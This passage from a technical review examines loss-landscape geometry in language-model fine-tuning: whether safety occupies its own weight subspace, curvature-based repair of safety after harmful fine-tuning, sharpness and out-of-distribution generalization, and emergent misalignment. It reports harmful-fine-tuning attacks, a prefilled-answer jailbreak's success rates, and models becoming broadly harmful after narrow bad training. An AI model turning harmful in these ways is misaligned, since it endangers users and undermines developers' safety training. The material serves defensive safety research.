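A variant of AsFT provides more direct evidence for separation. It estimates harmful directions from harmful data, without using the base model, and steers fine-tuning away from them. On the news task with 10% harmful examples, this reduced unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0% on average and left accuracy at about 84%. The full AsFT penalty reduced unsafe answers to 3.2%, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from restricting other directions.

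### Projecting fine-tuning updates

*LoX* (2025) proposes that a model's safety lies in the leading singular directions of its alignment update, the difference between the chat model and the base model. On this account, fine-tuning harms safety by counteracting the update in those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions are specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights:

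1. Subtract each of the base model's weight matrices from the corresponding matrix in the chat model, and compute the singular value decomposition of the difference.
2. Collect the top k left singular vectors, which are directions in the layer's output, into a matrix U. The projection is then P = UUᵀ.
3. Fine-tune the chat model on either useful or harmful data, and call the resulting weight change Δ.
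4. Add only PΔ to the chat model, which keeps the part of the change inside the subspace, or only Δ − PΔ, which removes that part.

One control used k randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment update instead of the top k, and the other used the top k singular vectors of a random matrix.

The useful data were math problems, and the harmful data were unsafe answers from BeaverTails. A judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows Ponkshe and colleagues' results from keeping a quarter of the singular directions. The math and harm scores come from separate fine-tuning runs, and the random column uses the random-matrix control.

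| Model | Math accuracy before and after full update | Math, top quarter | Math, random quarter | Harm before and after full update | Harm, top quarter | Harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
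| Llama 2 7B | 20%, 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

The top directions did not contain an unusually large share of the useful or harmful updates. The share of squared length that the projection kept grew in proportion to k, and was about the same for both kinds of update and the random controls. But movement along the top directions had a larger effect. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions, which make both useful and harmful training more effective.

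The two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In both, the top quarter produced about twice as much of the full update's effect as the random quarter did, for math and for harm. In Llama 2, however, the top quarter produced 36% of the increase in harm and the random quarter produced 10%, while their shares of the math gain were 40% and 30%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top quarter increased harm more than the random quarter did but didn't improve math.

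This could indicate partial separation in the larger models, but the math results are too imprecise to tell. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by only 7 to 11 points in the three larger models, and chance can shift a score on this test by about a point. So the evidence that the top directions strengthen both kinds of training equally is good for the small models but inconclusive for the larger ones.

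To test protection more directly, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. As they removed more directions, harm and math accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced math accuracy faster than removing random ones, but reduced harm at a similar rate. On this evidence, removing the top alignment directions would be a worse defense than removing random ones.

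Several checks make other explanations less likely. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed almost constant and the models rarely refused harmless requests, so general damage and excessive refusal don't explain the results. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from math in any of ten layers. The results also held for a small Llama model that Ponkshe and colleagues trained for safety with DPO.

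They then compared the leading output directions of different updates. The overlap between two subspaces is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m),

where the columns of Q and R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces, k and m are the numbers of columns, and ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.1.

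The largest overlap was between the updates from useful and harmful fine-tuning. If safety had its own subspace, we might instead expect alignment training and harmful fine-tuning to share it, since they push safety in opposite directions. The result may be partly because the useful and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the model's developer produced the alignment update differently. But useful updates also overlapped more with the researchers' own safety training than with harmful updates, which this difference in training can't explain.

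### Singular vectors and Fisher eigenvectors

These experiments test the top singular vectors of an alignment update, which show where training moved the weights farthest, rather than the directions the Fisher matrix identifies, to which the model is most sensitive. Suppose alignment training moves the weights by 1 along a direction with a safety curvature of 0.01, and by 0.1 along a perpendicular direction with a curvature of 100. If the two directions correspond to separate singular terms, the singular value decomposition ranks the first higher. But undoing the first movement raises the safety loss by only 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the second.

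The projection is also much coarser than a set of Fisher eigenvectors, because it selects directions in a layer's output and keeps every input direction. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the top quarter contains 1,024 output directions, or about 4.2 million weight directions. Even the top 1%, the smallest subspace Ponkshe and colleagues tested, would contain about 160,000 weight directions.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one active only on harmful requests and the other only on math problems, and both affect the same output. The weight on the first input matters only for refusal, and the weight on the second matters only for math. The Fisher matrices for refusal and math therefore have perpendicular leading eigenvectors, so the two behaviors are completely separate in weight space. But a projection that acts on the output keeps or removes both weights together, which makes the behaviors look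 inseparable.

An alignment update includes everything a developer taught the chat model, such as following instructions and holding a conversation, so its top directions probably affect more than safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also trained base models only on safe answers. But the resulting version of Llama 2 7B still had a harm score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official chat model. It had learned so little about refusing that its update is a poor guide to which directions affect safety.

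The experiments are good evidence against defenses that treat the leading output directions of an alignment update as specific to safety. They don't show that refusal and capability share their sharpest weight directions. They are also compatible with the pruning study, which found refusal-specific weights only after excluding those important for following ordinary instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't similarly exclude the shared directions.

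Researchers could directly test whether refusal has its own directions by comparing its leading Fisher eigenvectors with those for other skills. To test whether protecting these directions preserves refusal during fine-tuning, they could remove the part of each update that lies along the refusal-specific eigenvectors. They could then compare the results with two controls that remove the same number of directions, one using random directions and the other using capability-specific eigenvectors.

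### Does the loss on harmful content keep its shape?

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* offers another argument for separation. The study fine-tuned three chat models and computed the correlation between the losses on individual examples before and after training. For harmful requests from HEx-PHI, the correlation was above 0.99 after LoRA training and between 0.85 and 0.99 after training all the weights. For ordinary instructions, code, medical questions and reading comprehension, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

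The study concludes that fine-tuning leaves a distinct safety region of the loss landscape largely undisturbed. But a correlation shows only whether the examples keep their relative order and spacing. If the losses on three harmful answers fall from 6, 8 and 10 to 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the model has become much more likely to give all three answers. Also, HEx-PHI consists of requests without reference answers. If the study computed the loss on the requests themselves, it measured how well the model predicts their wording, not whether the model refuses them.

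The study also compared the shape of the loss around the original and fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. It moved the weights along two directions based on gradients from harmful and harmless inputs, and estimated the curvature at each point on a 20 × 20 grid. The measure of structural change was

(1 − |correlation between the two curvature maps|) × 100%.

The measure was 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for ordinary instructions. It ignores the overall size of the curvature, so it would be zero even if fine-tuning made every point ten times as sharp. It also uses an absolute value, so it would be zero if every upward curve became an equally strong downward one. The results are therefore compatible with the large changes in refusal curvature that Guo and colleagues found. They also cover only two directions out of billions.

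### Repairing safety with curvature

The repair method in the same study is useful even if this account of the landscape is wrong. It raises the loss on a set of harmful examples while limiting the increase in loss on a set of ordinary ones. The basic update is

Δ = H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the loss on ordinary ones. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each component of the gradient by the curvature along that eigenvector, so the weights move mostly where ordinary performance is least sensitive.

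Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss, g, is (1, 1), and the curvature of the ordinary loss is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Raising the harmful loss by 0.1 with a plain gradient step increases the ordinary loss by 0.126. A curvature-aware step, which goes along (0.01, 1), increases it by only 0.005. The increase is smaller because the step mostly follows the second axis, where the harmful loss has a slope but the ordinary loss is relatively flat. The method can use this separation without locating a safety subspace.

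The method approximates H⁻¹ for LoRA's added weights from a short history of gradient changes. The preprint of *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* tested it on models fine-tuned on the Dolly instruction dataset. The first three result columns show the share of AdvBench requests that got harmful answers, and the last three show the loss on Dolly.

| Model | Harmful answers, original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Dolly loss, original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
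|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The repair removed most of the harm but lost roughly 8% to 14% of the improvement on Dolly. It also raised Qwen's math score from 60.2% to 75.1%, close to the original 76.4%, so it may have partly reversed the fine-tuning. Qwen's VISAGE score rose from 21.1 to 56.1, which means random noise was also less likely to stop the model from refusing.

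The repair was less complete against an attack that begins the model's answer with words other than a refusal. This attack succeeded 47.4% of the time on the original Llama 3.1, 78.4% after fine-tuning, and 63.0% after the repair.

A competing method in the same tests, SaLoRA, keeps LoRA's added features perpendicular to the model's original safety features. In Llama 2, Qwen and Llama 3.1, it did not measurably increase the loss on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It prevented all harmful answers in Llama 2, but Qwen still gave harmful answers to 3.4% of requests and Llama 3.1 to 8.1%.

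## Out-of-distribution generalization: does flatness help?

The comparisons of sharpness and generalization so far used new data from the same source as the training data. Many researchers also expect flat solutions to do better when the source changes, such as from photographs to sketches. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the intuition about a slightly shifted loss surface applies here too. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

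1. The change in the inputs affects the model in the same way as some change in its weights.
2. That weight change is small enough to stay in the flat region.
3. The measured sharpness covers that kind of weight change.
4. The right answers stay the same.

### Shifted inputs and changed weights

For a single input, the first premise is exactly true. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so shifting x by d changes the layer's output by Wd. We can get the same output by leaving x alone and adding

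Δ = W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

to W, because Δx is then equal to Wd. The length of this weight change is ‖Wd‖/‖x‖, and no shorter change has the same effect.

However, different inputs usually need different weight changes. Suppose the layer has a single weight of 1, and the inputs 1 and −1 both shift up by 0.1. To get the shifted inputs' outputs from the original inputs, the weight would have to be 1.1 for the first input and 0.9 for the second. One shared change is enough for some simple shifts, but not for turning photographs into sketches. Darkening every image by 10% is equivalent to shrinking W by 10%, and adding the same pattern to every image is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a constant that it adds to its output.

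Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when every input gets the same weight change, so it can miss most of the loss increase from a distribution shift. In the earlier case of 10,000 memorized examples, each example's loss had a curvature of 100 along its own direction and 1 along a direction shared by all of them. A step of 0.1 applied to every example in the same direction raises the average loss by at most 0.005. But if the shift acts on each example like a step of 0.1 along that example's own direction, the average loss rises by 0.5.

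The trace of the Hessian is more useful here than the top eigenvalue. If every example's loss is at a minimum, separate steps of length r raise the average loss by at most ½r² times the trace, to second order. In this example the trace is 101, which gives a limit of 0.505. For an input shift of relative size q = ‖d‖/‖x‖, the average loss therefore rises by at most

½ q² ‖W‖² tr(H₁),

where H₁ is the first layer's block of the Hessian. If ‖W‖² tr(H₁) is 20, a 10% shift adds at most 0.1 nats. A shift as long as the input itself could add 10 nats, so the formula is no help for sketches, whose pixels may have little in common with those of photographs.

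The factor ‖W‖² matters because some weights have no effect on the training loss, such as those connected to pixels that are blank in every training image. Those weights can still be large, and they can make the output wrong when one of those pixels isn't blank in a new image.

The formula also depends on two conditions that real tests rarely meet. It involves only the first layer, while most sharpness measures cover the whole network, so a model can look sharp because of its later layers and still tolerate shifted inputs. It also assumes the loss has zero slope on every example. At an ordinary minimum, the slopes of different examples average to zero, but they need not cancel when each example gets its own weight change.

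### A bound based on sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, prove a more general result. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells. Within a cell, the loss on any example differs from the loss on a training example by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

OOD loss ≤ training loss + M·D + 2ε + 3M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n).

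Here M is the highest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. D is the sum of the differences between the shares of the old and new data that fall in each cell. If the new data differ only within cells, D is zero and ε covers the whole change.

A second theorem limits ε by the sharpness ‖w‖² tr(H), which combines weight size and trace in the same way as the formula above. It has restrictive assumptions:

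- The network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights.
- Within each cell, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input changes at a limited rate.
- The training example with the highest loss in each cell is close to a point where the loss is lowest.

The theorem also holds only with some probability over the random weights. In one corollary, Zou and colleagues assume that the squared length of each input equals its number of entries. Under that assumption, their formula gives a probability of only about 20%, though it is higher for longer inputs.

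The first bound can also be too loose to use. In one of their experiments, with 500 training examples and 1,000 cells, the last term alone is about 5M at δ = 0.05, although the loss can never exceed M. Reducing that term to 0.1M with the same number of cells would take about 1.25 million examples. Using fewer cells would also reduce the term, but larger cells have a larger ε. Even a tighter upper bound would not show that sharp models do badly, since a sharp model's loss can be far below its bound.

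Zou and colleagues also illustrate the theory with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to a linear model. The penalty raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so ordinary sharpness goes up, but their measure goes down because the weights shrink. In their experiment, a stronger penalty reduced the error on shifted data, but the shift changed the right answers, contrary to the fourth premise. The error fell because smaller weights make less extreme predictions, not because the minimum was flatter in the ordinary sense. For example, if the true coefficient changes from 1 to −1, a model that learned 1 is off by 2, and a model that learned 0.5 is off by 1.5.

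Their experiments with neural networks are more relevant. They tested models on handwritten digits rotated to new angles, pictures in a new style, and tissue slides from a new hospital. In all three, flatter models tended to be more accurate on the new data. For the pictures and slides, they measured sharpness only in the last layer. They also aligned the results from different test sources before plotting them together, and judged the trends from the plots.

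### Sharper models that did better

Andriushchenko and colleagues had already run a broader test using adaptive sharpness, and in several cases they found the opposite. The table shows Kendall's τ between sharpness and error for two groups of image classifiers. The first group was trained only on ImageNet. The second consists of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger dataset, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. A positive value means that flatter models tended to make fewer errors. "Rescaled" means that they first corrected for the scale of the outputs.

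| Models and measure | ImageNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, worst case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| Same, worst case, rescaled | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Same, average, rescaled | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 72 CLIP models, worst case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| Same, worst case, rescaled | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
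| Same, average, rescaled | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 |

Among the CLIP models, sharper ones usually did better on the new sources, but this probably doesn't mean that sharpness itself helps. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that higher learning rates during fine-tuning led to flatter models but also changed CLIP's original features more, and those features made it robust. Comparing models that had moved equally far from CLIP would be a better test of flatness.

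They conclude that none of their settings supports the idea that flat models generalize better. The third row of the table is an exception, but the result depends on the model and the perturbation size. For vision transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the same measure gave slightly negative correlations on all three new sources. For the CLIP models, changing the perturbation size moved τ on artistic renditions from −0.36 to 0.26.

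The language results are harder to dismiss. The 50 BERT models discussed earlier performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, but their error ranged from 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. All 12 versions of the sharpness measure correlated negatively with that error, from −0.09 to −0.58, meaning that sharper models tended to have lower error.

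### Tests since then

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, suggest that good models can be sharp because a task that requires fine distinctions may need a sharper solution. On artificial classification problems, a tighter boundary between classes made the minimum sharper even when the model generalized perfectly. In larger experiments, weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness.

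Recent work on language models gives mixed evidence, and little of it directly tests models on new data sources. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on four commercial datasets. Among models with the same validation loss, the trace of the Fisher matrix did not reliably improve predictions of answer quality. The answers were for the task the models had trained on, so this mostly tests in-distribution generalization.

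Another of their results is closer to an OOD test. Models trained with the optimizer Muon ended in flatter minima than models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and kept more of their general ability to follow instructions. But the Muon runs also used a learning rate about a third of AdamW's, which may have helped preserve that ability.

*TuneAhead* (2026) uses flatness to predict how well fine-tuning will work. After a short trial run, it adds random noise to the weights and measures the average rise in loss. The paper reports that this measure separates datasets on which the model generalizes well from those it overfits. This makes flatness useful for choosing data, but it doesn't show that the flatter of two solutions to the same task is better.

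*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes that lowering sharpness while fine-tuning robot-control models helps them follow instructions in combinations of scenes and commands outside the fine-tuning data. As with SAM, the training method could help for reasons other than lower sharpness.

### Sources that disagree

Flatness can do harm when the training data come from several sources that pull the weights in different directions. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, analyze a model trained on K sources and tested on others drawn from the same population of sources. To leading order, its expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by

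tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(2K) + ½σ² tr(H).

H is the average Hessian, Σ measures how much the sources' gradients differ, and σ is the standard deviation of random noise added to the final weights. The first term is lower when the loss is sharper. In a flat direction the average loss hardly constrains the weights, so a small disagreement between sources can move the solution far. The table shows the two terms for a single direction with five sources, a gradient variance of 1, and noise of 0.1.

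| Curvature | Loss from disagreement | Loss from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.501 |

The best curvature here is about 4.5, which lies between the flattest and sharpest solutions. Ballas and Diou conclude that training should aim for both flatness and agreement between sources. They report that a method based on this idea set a new record on DomainBed, a standard set of out-of-distribution tests.

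However, the theorem favors flatness only because noise is added to the weights. The paper suggests that randomness in training could have a similar effect, but without noise in the weights, the theorem's second term disappears, and the remaining term gives no reason to prefer a flat solution.

### Minima in different places

Two equally sharp minima can have different losses on new data. Suppose a model with one weight x has the training loss (x² − 1)². It has minima at 1 and −1, both with zero loss and a curvature of 8. If the loss on new data is (x − 1)², it is 0 at the first minimum and 4 at the second. Any measure of sharpness computed from the training loss has the same value at both minima.

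Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found something similar in BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words would classify both as implied. The BERT models came from the same set of 100 that Andriushchenko and colleagues sampled, and differed only in their random seeds.

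To see whether two models share a basin, Juneja and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from one model to the other. The height of the barrier between models θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

In the one-weight example, the barrier between the two minima is 1, at x = 0. Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any part of the line as the distance between two models, and grouped the models by distance. One group tended to rely on shared words, while the other was more sensitive to sentence structure. A model's group predicted its accuracy on the shared-words part of HANS much better than its sharpness did.

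Training time did not explain which basin a model was in either. In similar experiments on recognizing paraphrases, models near the edge of the worse basin sometimes drifted toward the better one, but those near the center of the worse basin moved deeper into it. However, the two groups of MNLI models also differed in accuracy on ordinary test data, so the basins may not be specific to OOD behavior.

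These basins are defined by straight lines between models' weights. Ballas and Diou describe another 2026 study in which curved paths of low loss connected image models that had good OOD performance to ones that had bad OOD performance. Two models can therefore be in separate basins by the straight-line test but in the same connected region of low loss, and staying in such a region doesn't guarantee good OOD performance.

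### Averaging weights

SWAD, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the weights from many steps of a training run to find a flat minimum and so improve OOD performance. Zou and colleagues included it in their tests on rotated digits. Averaging can also help without changing the curvature. If a model has a single weight x and loss 5x², and training bounces x between 1 and −1, the loss is 5 at both points but 0 at their average, and the curvature is 10 everywhere. So when averaging improves OOD performance, it may be because the weights are in a better position within the same basin rather than in a flatter basin.

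Averaging fails when the weights come from opposite sides of a barrier. In the example with minima at 1 and −1, the average is again 0, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. Juneja and colleagues suggest this could explain why averaging separately fine-tuned models works well for images but less well for text classifiers. SWAD should have this problem less often because it averages points from a single run.

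### When the stable solution is the unwanted one

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, as with the insecure code discussed earlier. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model could fit the bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or by becoming harmful only on medical questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

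If the general solution is also the flatter one, then using SAM or another method that favors flat minima, or choosing the flattest of several fine-tuned models, could make broad misalignment more likely. Sharpness on the medical data doesn't indicate which solution is safer, because both give the same answers there. In one sense the general solution has better OOD generalization, since it extends the pattern in the training data to new subjects. Flatness could therefore predict which patterns spread to new subjects and still be a bad way to choose a model.

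Training can also favor the general solution when it is no flatter than the narrow one. Suppose a model has two weights, g for harmfulness on every subject and m for harmfulness on medical questions only. Its harmfulness score is 2g + 0.5m on medical questions and 2g on everything else. Both weights start at 0, and fine-tuning with squared error raises the medical score to 2. The general solution (g = 1, m = 0) and the narrow one (g = 0, m = 4) have exactly the same Hessian, but the general one is four times closer to the start, so gradient descent ends near it, at about g = 0.94 and m = 0.24. If the training data also included harmless answers on other subjects, only the narrow solution would fit all of it.

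In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for less harmful solutions by changing only the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on other subjects. They found no convincing pair. The largest differences shrank as the number of test answers grew, as we would expect if they were mostly chance. The experiment doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare, because it covers one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have ended in the same basin.

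There may also be no single general solution. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models were most harmful on prompts similar to the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. This correlation overstates how predictable individual answers are, because they averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the best result.

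They also compared the directions in activation space that separated harmful from harmless behavior. In one model, the cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. So even if the general solution is more stable for one dataset, it may not be for another.

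Superficial features of the data can also make misalignment look more or less stable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. A fair comparison of the narrow and general solutions would therefore need training data with the same format and response length, as well as equal loss on the narrow task.
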